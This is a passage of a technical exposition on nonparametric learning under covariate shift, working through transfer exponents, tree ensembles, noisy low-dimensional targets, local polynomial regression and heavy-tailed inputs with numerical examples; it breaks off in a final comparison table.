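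The gap between g and γ + d opens when the bad coverage is confined to a small region. Let the target be uniform on a D-dimensional cube, and let the source density be proportional to the distance from an e-dimensional slice of the cube, raised to the power c. The ball ratio at the slice gives γ = c for every e. To find g, group the cells by distance. There are about r^(−e) · j^(D−e−1) cells at distance j · r from the slice, each with a ratio of about (j · r)^(−c). Adding them up gives

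S(r) ≈ r^(−(e+c)) · Σ_j j^(D−e−1−c), with j up to about 1/r

If e + c exceeds D, the sum over j stays bounded and g = e + c. If e + c is less than D, the many well-covered cells far from the slice dominate and g = D. For D = 10, c = 5, β = 1 and m = 1, the amounts of source data compare as follows:

| Where the source density vanishes | γ + d | g | Growth in n_P for a tenth of the excess error, by γ | The same, by g |
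|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a point | 15 | 10 | 1 billion times | 3.2 million times |
| On a 7-dimensional slice | 15 | 12 | 1 billion times | 32 million times |
| On a 9-dimensional slice | 15 | 14 | 1 billion times | 316 million times |

**A single badly covered point in ten dimensions costs nothing in the exponent**, since 10 is also the dimension of the target.

Galbraith and Kpotufe tested the difference between the two exponents in a simulation with 1,000 source and 100 target examples. The best possible classifier for their problem had an error rate of 0.18. Over 10 runs, the tree's error followed g and not γ, which supports averaging as a way of ranking shifts. The simulation used only one pair of sample sizes, so it could not test the exponents in the oracle rate, which describe how the error changes as the samples grow.

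### Random cells and ensembles

Many popular tree methods combine many trees whose cuts are partly random, and S(r) can behave quite differently for them. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly analyse Mondrian trees, which cut the space parallel to the axes at random positions. On a line, the cuts fall independently with an average spacing of 1/λ, so λ corresponds to 1/r. The estimate at x averages the labels in the cells that contain x across all the trees. Its noise depends on the source mass of the union of these cells.

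When the target is uniform on [0, 1] and the source density is proportional to x^c, for an integer c above 1, Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly prove that the average of one over the source mass is infinite with c trees or fewer. They also prove that c + 2 or more trees achieve the best possible regression rate, n^(−2β/(2β+c)). Neither result covers c + 1 trees.

The infinite average comes from tiny cells at zero. In a single tree, an input x close to zero falls in a cell that runs from 0 to s. For s to be small, both x and the distance from x to the next cut must be small, so the probability density of s is about λs. The cell has source mass s^(c+1), so the average contains the integral of λs/s^(c+1) = λ · s^(−c) near zero, which is infinite. With T trees, the union of the cells is small only if every tree cuts just to the right of x. The density of s is then of order s^T, and the integral of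 s^(T−c−1) is finite when T exceeds c.

A single tree can still learn when the average is infinite, because an empty cell causes only a bounded error. The error bound reflects this by capping one over the source mass at n. For c = 2 and β = 1, the capped bound gives a squared error of order n^(−4/9) for one tree, which shrinks more slowly than the n^(−1/2) for four trees.

A single tree with cells of equal size doesn't have this problem, since its leftmost cell always has source mass r^(c+1), so the ensemble here corrects a weakness that the random cuts introduced. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly offer the result as an explanation of why ensembles often hold up better than single models when inputs change, and they cite experiments on image corruption, financial losses and brain signals. It may be part of the explanation, but the example is one-dimensional, and its trees' cuts don't depend on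 the data, unlike those in ordinary random forests. The example also requires few trees, only 12 even for c = 10, while common random forests have a hundred or more.

### Why coverage near the decision boundary matters most

The sum S(r) treats all target inputs alike, but a classifier does not need equally fine cells everywhere. Where f(x) is at least 2τ away from 1/2, a cell of size about (τ/L)^(1/β) can vote on x. As in the case of clear-cut labels, it doesn't have to shrink as the sample grows. If its source mass is p, it contains about n_P · p examples, and the probability of a wrong majority is at most about

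exp(−2 · n_P · p · τ²)

This eventually falls below any power of n_P, however small p is. Near the decision boundary, where f(x) = 1/2, the cells have to keep shrinking, so the error there determines the rate in the long run. Galbraith and Kpotufe show that the growth exponent of the sum over only the cells near the boundary can then replace g.

Their example has a uniform target on [0, 1], a source density proportional to x^c with c above 1, and label probability f(x) = x. The boundary is at 1/2. Here β = 1 and m = 1, because the target inputs with f within t of 1/2 have probability 2t. Over the whole interval g = c, so the oracle rate has the exponent

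β(m+1)/(2β+βm+g) = 2/(3+c)

Around 1/2, however, the source density is bounded away from zero. The sum over the cells there grows only like r^(−1), so 1 replaces c and the exponent becomes 2/4 = 1/2, the same as target labels would give. For c = 5 and a million source labels, with constants set to 1, this lowers the excess error from 0.032 to 0.001.

A tree with a single cell size cannot achieve this. The best cell size near the boundary is n_P^(−1/4), which is about 1/32 for a million labels. With c = 5, the three leftmost cells of this size contain 9% of the target inputs but on average only 0.7 source examples in total, so the tree needs much larger cells on the left. A cell of side 1/4 contains about 244 source examples, and at most a quarter of their labels are expected to be 1, so the vote is almost certainly right.

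The improvement also requires a minimum sample size. The cell from 0 to 1/4 has source mass 4^(−(1+c)), so it contains no more than one source example on average until n_P exceeds

4^(1+c)

The general formula of Galbraith and Kpotufe gives the same threshold, although it appears as 4^c in their worked example. The threshold is 64 labels for c = 2, about 4,000 for c = 5 and about a million for c = 9. The faster rate starts to become possible at these sizes, but a reliable vote takes perhaps 20 or 30 times as many labels. For c = 9 and a million labels, the poor coverage on the left still matters, even though the asymptotic rate does not reflect it.

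Nearest-neighbour methods automatically widen their neighbourhoods where data are sparse, so they don't need different settings in different places. In this example, the vicinity measure of Fujikawa and colleagues also gives the exponent 1/2, up to a logarithmic factor, for a nearest-neighbour classifier with a single k. At x = 0 the vicinity extends a distance of 1/4, as in the tree argument.

So the location of gaps in the source data matters in classification, though not in regression. If the source density in the example were proportional to |x − 1/2|^c, the sum near the boundary would grow as fast as the whole sum, and the exponent would stay at 2/(3+c). Similarly, if someone removes the ambiguous pictures from an image collection, it may cover the target's typical inputs very well but contain few examples near the decision boundary, where examples matter most for classification.

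## Targets that lie near a low-dimensional surface

In several earlier examples, every target input lay exactly on a sheet, but real inputs rarely do. One person's handwritten digits may have few degrees of freedom, but a scanner adds a little noise to each pixel, which can move an image in any direction. Strictly speaking, the target then has the full dimension D, however faint the noise. Wang and colleagues calculate how much noise it takes for this to matter.

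Their model generates a target input in two steps. A smooth function φ turns a random point V of a d-dimensional cube into a point on the surface, and a perturbation then moves that point off the surface:

X = φ(V) + δ · U

U and V are independent, and each of V's D coordinates lies between −1 and 1. The surface has thickness δ, and setting δ = 0 gives the exact surface. The function φ neither stretches nor shrinks small distances by more than a constant factor, and the densities of U and V stay above a positive constant. The source has a positive density around the target point in all D dimensions.

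The label depends on the perturbed input X, so f can change across the layer as well as along it.

### Ball mass above and below the thickness

A ball around a target point with a radius r much larger than δ contains the whole thickness of the layer, so its target mass grows like r^d, as it would for an exact surface. At radii below δ, the target inputs extend in all D directions around the point. A ball of radius δ has mass of order δ^d, and a smaller ball has a share (r/δ)^D of that. Therefore, up to constants,

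Q(B(x,r)) = r^d if r ≥ δ, and δ^(d−D) · r^D if r ≤ δ

Suppose a million target inputs fill a flat slab of area 1 and thickness 0.02, so that δ = 0.01. A ball of radius 0.1 centred in the slab contains about 31,300 of them, and halving the radius leaves about a quarter. A ball of radius 0.005 contains about 26, and halving that radius leaves an eighth. The counts therefore scale as if the slab were two-dimensional at the larger radii and three-dimensional at the smaller ones.

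The source mass shrinks like r^D at every radius, so the ratio of target to source mass grows as the ball shrinks, until it levels off at about δ^(d−D) when r = δ. Since the transfer exponent γ depends on arbitrarily small balls, it is 0 for every positive δ but D − d when δ = 0. With D = 10, d = 2 and δ = 0.1, the constant C in the definition of γ is only about 10^(−8), so a rate that ignores C is badly misleading. Wang and colleagues make the same point about applying the earlier theory directly to such targets.

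Zamolodtchikov's theory has a similar problem. It excludes exact surfaces, and the layer with δ = 0.1 meets the theory's condition on ball mass only with a constant of about 10^8.

### Where the rate changes

For a method that averages over a ball of radius h, the squared error at x is again a bias term plus a noise term. Up to constants it is

h^(2β) + 1 / (n_P · h^D + n_Q · Q(B(x,h)))

The denominator is the expected number of training examples in the ball.

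Suppose first that the best h is larger than δ. Then Q(B(x,h)) is of order h^d, exactly as if δ were zero. With the effective sample size n_eff = n_P^((2β+d)/(2β+D)) + n_Q, the best radius is n_eff^(−1/(2β+d)) and the squared error is of order

n_eff^(−2β/(2β+d))

This solution is consistent only if δ is smaller than the radius it gives. If δ is larger, the target mass of the ball is δ^(d−D) · h^D, and the two error terms are equal when

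h^(2β+D) · (n_P + n_Q · δ^(d−D)) = 1

The squared error is then of order

(n_P + n_Q · δ^(d−D))^(−2β/(2β+D))

The threshold thickness is thus n_eff^(−1/(2β+d)), the radius over which the best method would average if the targets lay exactly on the surface. A perturbation much smaller than this radius hardly changes which examples fall in the ball. Both formulas give the same order of error at the threshold, so the error does not jump there, although Wang and colleagues call the switch between them a phase transition.

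The lower bound comes from the same single-bump argument as before, except that the count of target evidence uses the new ball mass. No method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor. Wang and colleagues state the result for a single target point and add that it extends to the average over the target if their conditions hold everywhere.

When the targets lie in a thick layer around the surface, one target label is equivalent to δ^(d−D) source labels, regardless of sample size. If the targets lie exactly on the surface, this number keeps growing as the samples grow. The rate with source labels alone does not depend on δ or d, so the thickness affects only how many source labels a target label can replace.

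Setting n_P = 0 gives a result about noisy surfaces without shift, which Wang and colleagues believe is new. Bickel and Li (2007), in *Local polynomial regression on unknown manifolds*, had already observed that perturbations much smaller than the averaging radius do no harm, but they did not say what happens when the perturbations are larger.

### A million source labels and a thousand target labels

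Take D = 10, d = 2 and β = 1, with a million source labels and 1,000 target labels. The effective sample size is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, and the threshold thickness is 1,100^(−1/4), or about 0.17. With all constants set to 1:

| Thickness δ | Source labels per target label | Averaging radius | Squared error, both samples | Squared error, target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.17 | 1.2 million | 0.17 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
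| 0.2 | 390,000 | 0.19 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 0.3 | 15,000 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 256 | 0.31 | 0.096 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The figure of 1,100 in the first row overstates the source's contribution. On their own, the source labels would be worth 100 target labels, with the method averaging over a radius of 0.32. With 1,000 target labels as well, the radius is only 0.17, and a ball of that size contains on average about 30 target examples and 0.02 source examples, so the source has almost no effect. The formula is still correct to within a constant factor.

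A thicker region of target inputs around the surface makes the problem harder and the source sample relatively more useful. The source and target samples contribute equally at δ = 0.42, and the source contributes more above that. A team with few target labels therefore has more reason to keep its source data if its target inputs are noisy.

The threshold of 0.17 applies to δ, which limits each coordinate separately, so an input can move farther than δ in total. In a ten-dimensional cube of side 1, a perturbation with δ = 0.17 can move an input by up to 0.17 · √10, or about 0.54. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, changes of up to 0.01 per pixel can add up to a distance of 0.28. The theorem treats D as fixed, and its constants absorb such factors, so for images the threshold gives at best a rough order of magnitude.

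### The dimension a sample can resolve

In practice the thickness is fixed while the sample grows. Suppose δ = 0.05, again with D = 10, d = 2 and β = 1, but with target labels only. The threshold n_Q^(−1/4) falls to 0.05 at 160,000 labels. Up to that point the data behave as if they were two-dimensional, and going from 1,600 to 160,000 labels cuts the squared error from 0.025 to 0.0025. The next tenfold reduction takes a million times as many labels, or 160 billion, because the averaging ball now has to become smaller than the layer's thickness. Extrapolating from errors measured only up to 160,000 labels would wrongly suggest that 16 million were enough.

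The slowdown may not matter in practice. At the threshold the squared error is about δ^(2β), so for β up to 1 the error in estimating f is already down to roughly the amount by which f can change across the layer. An application that doesn't need greater accuracy can treat the targets as lying exactly on the surface.

The slow rate also applies only if f varies across the layer. Scanner noise, for instance, does not change which digit a person wrote. If the surface is a flat sheet and f depends only on the position along it, a learner that knows the sheet can project every input onto it and ignore the other directions. The problem is then d-dimensional, however thick the layer is. If the source fills the cube evenly, the projected source examples also cover the sheet evenly, so every source label becomes about as useful as a target label. The lower bound of Wang and colleagues doesn't rule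 this out, because it allows f to vary in every direction, but it is difficult to know which directions are noise.

Kpotufe's winding curve looks two-dimensional at large scales and one-dimensional up close. Noise has the opposite effect. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2024) write in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* that the measured dimension depends on the scale in almost any real dataset. Measurement error typically makes it very large at small scales, and curvature can inflate it at large ones. In their example, 1,000 points lie along a sine curve with vertical noise of standard deviation 0.025. An estimator that uses only each point's two nearest neighbours gives a dimension of about 2. Their method widens the neighbourhoods as long as the density inside them seems constant, and it recovers the one-dimensional curve.

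A method's error depends on the dimension of the data at the radius over which the method averages, but published estimates of dimension often refer to some other radius. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) notes that most local estimators fix the number of neighbours, which sets the radius only implicitly. With a larger sample, these estimators therefore measure the dimension at a smaller radius. This may partly explain why estimates for the same handwritten digits disagree so much. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), which measures the dimension of language models' internal representations, instead tries many neighbourhood sizes and picks one where the estimate is stable, usually about 32 neighbours.

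### Fitting a polynomial in place of an average

The formulas of Wang and colleagues hold for every β > 0, but a local average cannot reach them when f is very smooth. For β between 1 and 2, *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (2018) uses the standard condition

|f(z) − f(x) − ∇f(x) · (z − x)| ≤ L · ‖z − x‖^β

where ∇f(x) is the gradient, the vector of slopes at x. The function stays close to its tangent at x, but a local average makes no use of the tangent. Take f(z) = z, with inputs spread evenly over [0, 1], and estimate f(0) from all labels within 0.1. The average is about 0.05 and the true value is 0. Halving the radius halves this bias, so the bias is of order h even though f is as smooth as a function can be.

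The bias is smaller if the neighbours surround x evenly, because the errors due to the slope on opposite sides then cancel. Away from the edges, if the density varies smoothly, the bias is of order h². This is why some results for kernel averages extend beyond β = 1, as *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, mentions. But a plain average gains nothing from smoothness above 2. Counting on the cancellation is also risky under covariate shift, since a target point may lie at the edge of the layer or where the source thins out. Kpotufe and Martinet, and Pathak and colleagues, prove their guarantees only for β up to 1.

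Local polynomial regression removes the bias from the slope by estimating the slope along with the height. It finds the polynomial g that minimizes

Σ_i K((X_i − x)/h) · (Y_i − g(X_i − x))²

and takes g(0) as the estimate of f(x). The kernel K is zero outside a bounded window, and the degree ℓ of g is the largest integer not above β. Degree 0 gives the kernel average. In the example with f(z) = z, a straight line removes the bias completely.

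To see why this works in general, note that the estimate is still a weighted sum of labels, Σ w_i · Y_i. Least squares produces weights that add up to 1 and satisfy

Σ_i w_i · (product of up to ℓ coordinates of X_i − x) = 0

for every such product. The Taylor polynomial of f around x therefore contributes exactly f(x) to the sum. Only the remainder causes bias, and it is at most a constant times h^β. Some weights may be negative, which increases the noise, but only by a constant factor if the examples are well spread within the window. The earlier error formula thus holds with β above 1.

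In ten dimensions, with source labels alone, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes a million times as much data when β = 1 but only 1,000 times as much when β = 2.5. Greater smoothness also makes the source more useful, because the method can average over a larger ball. In the worked example, raising β from 1 to 2.5 makes a million source labels equivalent to about 630 target labels instead of 100. It also raises the threshold thickness from 0.17 to 0.35 and lowers the squared error for a thin layer from 0.030 to 0.005.

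The drawback is the number of coefficients to estimate. A quadratic in ten coordinates has 66, so a window with 30 examples cannot determine it. Wang and colleagues guard against unstable fits by setting the estimate to zero when the least-squares problem is nearly singular, although they found this unnecessary in their simulations.

Very thin targets cause a related problem. If the target inputs lie exactly on a flat sheet and there are no source examples nearby, the data do not determine the slope perpendicular to the sheet. All the best-fitting polynomials still agree at x, so the estimator can use any of them without first estimating the sheet. But the safeguard would reject the fit and return zero. The published proof also assumes that the data determine every slope, so it needs a repair for this case.

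High smoothness reduces the effect of dimension but does not remove it. In *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore study compositions of smooth functions that each depend on at most K variables. A weighted neural network estimates these compositions at a rate with K in place of D, up to logarithmic factors. Their theory requires large values of the density ratio to be very rare, so it does not apply to a target exactly on a surface inside an evenly spread source.

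### What the simulations test

Wang and colleagues ran two experiments with β and d known, both with D = 5 and β = 2.5. The regression function was

f(x) = Σ_i |x_i − x*_i|^2.5

where x* is the test point, and the labels had noise of variance 1. The source sample ranged from 100 to 10,000 and the target sample from 100 to 100,000. They repeated each setting 100 times and compared local polynomial regression on both samples with the same method on target labels alone.

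In the experiment with d = 2, the source filled a cube of side 1 and the target lay on a curved two-dimensional surface inside it. Using both samples gave a lower and less variable error, but the advantage faded as the target sample grew. The theory predicts this pattern, because 10,000 source labels are equivalent here to 10,000^(7/10), or about 630, target labels. Adding them should reduce the squared error to about a quarter with 100 target labels and to about 70% with 1,000, and make almost no difference with 100,000.

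The other experiment had a five-dimensional target. Source and target each filled a cube of side 1, and the cubes overlapped in 1/32 of their volume. At a test point inside the overlap, the source labels helped considerably. A second test point, with coordinates between 0.73 and 0.79, lay outside the source's support. (The paper lists the source cube as [0, 1]^5 and the target cube as [−0.5, 0.5]^5, but the second point is outside the source only if these are swapped.) At this point the two methods had the same error, so the source labels made no difference.

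Wang and colleagues conclude that their method is not susceptible to negative transfer, meaning that irrelevant source data do not make it worse. The experiment is a weak test of this, because their bandwidth formula uses the true source and target densities at the test point. The source density there is zero, so both methods used the same bandwidth. If the window is round and there are more than about 170 target labels, the window doesn't reach the nearest corner of the source cube, which is 0.6 away, so the two estimates are identical by construction. A user who doesn't know the densities might choose a wider window that includes distant source examples.

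With this choice of f, the experiments also cannot show an advantage of polynomials over averages. The slope and second derivatives of f are all zero at x*, so a plain average already has a bias of order h^2.5. The experiments do compare the value of the two samples.

The target in the surface experiment had no thickness, so the experiment could not show the change of regime. Bickel and Li varied the thickness in a small simulation without shift. Their 200 inputs lay near a curve in three dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 0.02 to 0.20 in each coordinate, and the noise had no significant effect on the error of local linear regression. This agrees with the theory, because the threshold for d = 1 and β = 2 is 200^(−1/5), or about 0.35, and all their noise levels were below it.

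## Sparse regions and heavy tails

A source can have the same dimension as the target and still contain very few examples of some target inputs. The source may be a hospital with records of only a handful of patients over ninety, while the target hospital treats hundreds of them. Where the source density p(x) is low, a local average needs a wider neighborhood to include enough examples. The kernel estimate behind the similarity measure ρ_h uses the same bandwidth everywhere, so it cannot widen the neighborhood in sparse regions. Letting the bandwidth vary by location reduces the error from these regions and extends the theory to inputs with no upper limit, such as incomes or waiting times.

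### A separate neighbourhood for each query

Suppose the source and target densities p and q change little within a ball of radius r around x. Up to a constant, the ball contains (n_P · p(x) + n_Q · q(x)) · r^D examples. The noise term is one over this number and the squared bias is r^(2β), as before. If we choose r separately at each x to make the two equal, the squared error at x is about

(n_P · p(x) + n_Q · q(x))^(−2β/(2β+D))

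and the total error is the average of this expression over target inputs.

The exponent shows why varying the radius helps. With a fixed bandwidth and only source labels, the noise at x is proportional to 1/p(x), so it is a thousand times greater where the density is a thousand times lower. When the radius is chosen separately at each x and β = D = 1, the error is proportional to p(x)^(−2/3), so the same drop in density raises it only a hundredfold. The wider ball adds some bias but greatly reduces the noise.

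At a point where p(x) is zero, the formula for source labels gives an infinite error, which is wrong, because a ball around that point can still contain source examples. The general version uses ball masses. The radius r solves

r^(2β) · (n_P · P(B(x,r)) + n_Q · Q(B(x,r))) = 1

and the squared error is of order r^(2β).

### Least squares adapts by itself

Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov (2022) show in *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator* that least squares adapts to the local density of the inputs without estimating that density or setting a radius at each query. Among all functions on [0, 1] whose slope never exceeds 1, the estimator picks the g with the smallest sum of squared errors, Σ (Y_i − g(X_i))². This criterion contains no bandwidth and weights all examples equally.

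Let t(x) be the solution of

t(x)² · P(B(x, t(x))) = log n / n

This is the equation for the best radius with β = 1 and source labels alone, except for the factor log n, which comes from requiring the guarantee to hold at all x at once. With probability tending to one, the least-squares fit differs from f(x) by at most a constant times t(x) at every x. No method can guarantee an error below t(x)/12 everywhere.

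The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the fit misses f by far more than t(x) at some point. Then one can move the fit towards f in a short interval around that point without breaking the slope limit. This changes the errors only on the examples in the interval, and there are enough of them that the sum of squared errors falls. That is impossible, because the original fit already had the smallest possible sum. Plentiful data elsewhere therefore cannot force an error far larger than t(x) in a sparse region.

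By contrast, a hard limit on the norm did badly under covariate shift in Ma and colleagues' kernel ridge regression. A plausible reason is that the norm limit caps a single total for the whole function, whereas the slope limit applies at each point separately.

The method still needs a bound on the slope of f, and the theorem requires the true slope to stay strictly below it. The theorem also assumes one-dimensional inputs and a source distribution that is a doubling measure. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov extend the result to neural networks with one hidden layer and at least n − 1 units, provided that the network satisfies the slope bound and training finds the exact minimum, neither of which ordinary training guarantees.

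To use target labels as well, the method fits the two samples separately and, at each x, keeps the fit with the smaller estimated t(x). Estimating t(x) requires only inputs, not labels, so an organisation that cannot share its labelled data could share its fitted function and a sample of unlabelled inputs instead. The result would be just as good up to constants.

### A faster rate for the same shift

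For the source density 3x² and a uniform target on [0, 1], with β = 1 and source labels alone, the transfer exponent earlier gave a rate of n^(−2/5), and ρ_h gave n^(−1/2). We can find the rate with a varying radius by splitting the target at x = n^(−1/5).

Below this point, the ball reaches past zero and has mass of order r³. The equation r² · n · r³ = 1 gives r = n^(−1/5) and a squared error of n^(−2/5). These inputs make up a share n^(−1/5) of the target, so they contribute

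n^(−1/5) · n^(−2/5) = n^(−3/5)

Above the split, the ball mass is of order x² · r, so the squared error is (n · x²)^(−2/3). Its integral is

n^(−2/3) · ∫ x^(−4/3) dx ≈ 3 · n^(−2/3) · n^(1/15) = 3 · n^(−3/5)

where x runs from n^(−1/5) to 1. Both parts have the same order, and the total error shrinks like **n^(−3/5)**. Least squares attains this rate up to a logarithmic factor. Cutting the error to a tenth now takes 46 times as much data, compared with 100 times at the rate n^(−1/2).

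The next table compares the two approaches for a million source labels, with L = 1 and noise variance 1. The error bound is the squared radius plus one over the number of examples. The fixed bandwidth of 0.027 is the best single choice for this sample.

| Query x | Best radius | Examples within it | Error bound | Error bound with radius 0.027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 250 | 0.0080 | 0.052 |
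| 0.1 | 0.025 | 1,560 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 0.5 | 0.0087 | 13,100 | 0.00015 | 0.00075 |
| 0.9 | 0.0059 | 28,700 | 0.00007 | 0.00074 |

The fixed bandwidth is right only near x = 0.1. Closer to zero, it includes about 20 examples when 250 would be better, and at larger x it averages over an unnecessarily wide interval. Averaged over the target distribution, the bound is about 0.0015 with the fixed bandwidth and 0.0006 with the varying one.

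For a source density proportional to x^c, the same calculation gives the rate n^(−3/(3+c)) if c is above 3/2, and the ordinary rate n^(−2/3) if c is below 3/2. A source density proportional to x therefore leaves the exponent unchanged, even though the average density ratio V² is infinite. With a fixed bandwidth, the rate worsens once c exceeds 1.

### Why the earlier lower bound still holds

The rate n^(−3/5) is consistent with the lower bound of n^(−1/2) from Pathak and colleagues, because that bound is for the hardest pairs whose ρ_h grows like h^(−2). In those pairs, every target input is badly covered. If the source mass of the ball around each input is about r² at the relevant radius r, the equation r² · n · r² = 1 gives a squared error of n^(−1/2) everywhere, and varying the radius between inputs does not improve the rate. With the density 3x², only the inputs near zero are badly covered.

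A fixed pair of positive densities on a line cannot behave like the hardest pairs at every sample size, because at almost every x, the mass of a ball of radius r around x is proportional to r once r is small enough. The lower-bound proofs therefore use a new pair for each sample size. Zamolodtchikov describes these pairs as approaching a limit so concentrated that it has no density.

*On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation* (Zhou and Yang, 2025) gives the relevant lower bound for a fixed source-target pair. It derives the minimax rate for every β > 0 when the target is uniform and the source density is proportional to x^c. With β = 1 and c = 2, the rate is n^(−3/5), so no method can improve on that exponent.

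A single bump at zero with radius and height n^(−1/5) shows why. About n · n^(−3/5) = n^(2/5) source examples fall under it, and each contributes evidence of order n^(−2/5). The total evidence is therefore of order one, so no method can reliably tell whether the bump is there. Missing it adds a squared error of order n^(−2/5) on a share n^(−1/5) of the target, or n^(−3/5) in total. One bump is enough for this argument, unlike in the unshifted case.

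As a user collects more data from one source for one target, they can expect the error to fall at the rate for that pair. A user who knows only how fast ρ_h grows has to allow for the hardest pair with that growth.

### When inputs have no upper limit

Waiting times often follow an exponential distribution, whose density is λ · e^(−λx) for positive x. The rate λ determines how fast the tail falls, and the mean is 1/λ. If the source has rate 4 and the target has rate 1, the density ratio q(x)/p(x) is e^(3x)/4, which is about 2,000 at x = 3 and about 800,000 at x = 5.

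As with the two normal distributions with different means, γ and ρ_h are both infinite, because 1/P(B(x,h)) grows like e^(4x) while the target density falls only like e^(−x).

Unbounded inputs don't always make both measures break down, contrary to what Zamolodtchikov writes. If source and target are the same exponential distribution, ρ_h is infinite but γ is 0. (The error rate of Kpotufe and Martinet still doesn't apply, since no finite number of balls covers an unbounded set.) If the source has rate 1 and the target rate 4, γ is 0 and ρ_h grows only like 1/h. Zamolodtchikov and Hang (2024), in *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift*, claim only that both become infinite when the target has the heavier tail, which is correct for exponential distributions.

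The source with rate 4 is still useful for the target with rate 1, because 86% of the target inputs lie below 2, where a million source labels provide plenty of data.

### How much of the target lies where the source is thin

Zamolodtchikov and Hang measure coverage by asking for which powers s the average

E_Q[ p(X)^(−s) ]

is finite. Zamolodtchikov calls this average, as a function of s, the transfer function. The integrability index s_P is the largest power for which it is finite, or more exactly the limit of such powers. The index s_Q is defined in the same way with the target density q in place of p. A low s_P means that much of the target lies where the source is thin.

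To see how s_P determines the error rate, let R = 2β/(2β+D), which is Stone's exponent, and take source labels alone. Where n_P · p(x) is below 1, there is typically no source example within distance 1 of x, and the squared error can be as large as a constant. For any s below s_P, Markov's inequality limits the share of such inputs:

Q(p(X) < 1/n_P) ≤ n_P^(−s) · E_Q[p(X)^(−s)]

Everywhere else the squared error is about (n_P · p(x))^(−R). If s_P exceeds R, the average of p(X)^(−R) is finite and the total is of order n_P^(−R), the rate without shift. If s_P is smaller than R, we can use the fact that n_P · p(x) is at least 1, so replacing R with a smaller s only increases the expression. The total is then at most of order n_P^(−s). Altogether, the error with source labels shrinks like

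n_P^(−min(s_P, R))

up to logarithmic factors and an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. With target labels alone, s_Q and n_Q take the place of s_P and n_P.

For exponential distributions, s_P is the target rate divided by the source rate. With β = D = 1, R is 2/3, so a source rate up to 1.5 times the target rate does not worsen the exponent of the error. Zamolodtchikov and Hang call this surprising, since such a source has far fewer examples in the tail. With a source rate of 4 and a target rate of 1, s_P is 1/4, and the error falls only like n_P^(−1/4).

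Heavy tails can slow learning even without a shift. A Pareto distribution with index a has a density proportional to (1 + x)^(−(a+1)), which falls much more slowly than an exponential density. Its s_Q is a/(a+1). When a is less than 2, s_Q is below 2/3 and the variance is infinite. In any dimension, Lipschitz functions keep Stone's exponent if the inputs have a finite moment of some order above 2.

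The following pairs, all with β = D = 1, cover the main cases:

| Source | Target | s_P | s_Q | Exponent, source labels only | Exponent, target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, rate 1.2 | Exponential, rate 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Exponential, rate 4 | Exponential, rate 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 2/3 |
| Pareto, index 3 | Pareto, index 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Pareto, index 1 | Pareto, index 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
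| Exponential, rate 1 | Pareto, index 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 2/3 |

In the last row, the source density falls so much faster than the target density that no positive power works. The error with source labels still goes to zero, but more slowly than any negative power of n_P.

### Choosing k from a rough density estimate

Zamolodtchikov and Hang show that using the same k everywhere, as the usual nearest-neighbour estimate does, can slow convergence. The estimate fails where n_P · p(x) is below k, because the k nearest neighbours are then far from x. The target share of this region is about (k/n_P)^(s_P), and the noise elsewhere is 1/k. The two are equal at k = n_P^(s_P/(1+s_P)), so when this trade-off limits the rate, the exponent is s_P/(1+s_P) instead of s_P. For the exponential pair with rates 4 and 1, the exponent drops from 1/4 to 1/5. With a million source labels and constants set to 1,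 the error is 0.063 instead of 0.032.

Their local version sets k(x) proportional to (n_P · p̂(x))^R, up to logarithmic factors. Here p̂(x) is an estimate of the source density based on the distance between x and its ℓ-th nearest source input, with ℓ of order log n_P. For a million source examples, log n_P is about 14, and a density estimate based on 14 neighbours is often off by a quarter or more. This error does little harm because k(x) only needs to be right to within a constant factor. A larger ℓ would make the estimate steadier but blur the density where it changes quickly.

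For two samples, the estimate picks a number of neighbours from each and averages all their labels. The denser sample supplies more neighbours, so it has more influence at that x. The user doesn't have to know s_P or s_Q, but the formula for k(x) requires R, and therefore β.

### When two samples are better than either

In the earlier theory, using both samples gave an error of the same order as using the better one alone. This holds for the hardest pairs of source and target distributions, but for ordinary pairs, an estimate whose neighbourhood varies across the input space can achieve a smaller order of error by using both. The source sample may be denser in one region and the target sample in another, and the estimate can use each where it has more data.

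The pointwise error is at most the smaller of (n_P · p(x))^(−R) and (n_Q · q(x))^(−R). The smaller of two positive numbers is never more than a weighted geometric mean of them, so for any u between 0 and R it is at most

n_P^(−u) · n_Q^(−(R−u)) · p(x)^(−u) · q(x)^(−(R−u))

Hölder's inequality guarantees that the average of this over the target is finite if u/s_P + (R−u)/s_Q is below 1. A suitable u exists if at least one of the indices is above R. If one is above R and the other below, the borderline value is

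u = s_P · (R − s_Q) / (s_P − s_Q)

which gives Zamolodtchikov's multiplicative rate, n_P^(−u) · n_Q^(−(R−u)), up to logarithmic factors. It beats both single-sample rates when n_Q lies strictly between n_P and n_P^(s_P/s_Q). Outside this range, or if both indices are on the same side of R, the better of the two single-sample rates applies.

The second and fourth pairs in the table each have one index below 2/3 and one above. In the exponential pair, the source covers the target poorly, and the multiplicative rate requires fewer target labels than source labels. In the Pareto pair, the target's own tail is too heavy and the source covers it better than a target sample would, so the rate requires fewer source labels than target labels.

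Take the exponential pair with a million source labels and 10,000 target labels. Here s_P = 1/4, s_Q = 1 and R = 2/3, so u = 1/9. The multiplicative rate applies for n_Q between 32 and a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the results are:

| Labels used | Formula | Error scale |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | n_P^(−1/4) | 0.032 |
| Target only | n_Q^(−2/3) | 0.0022 |
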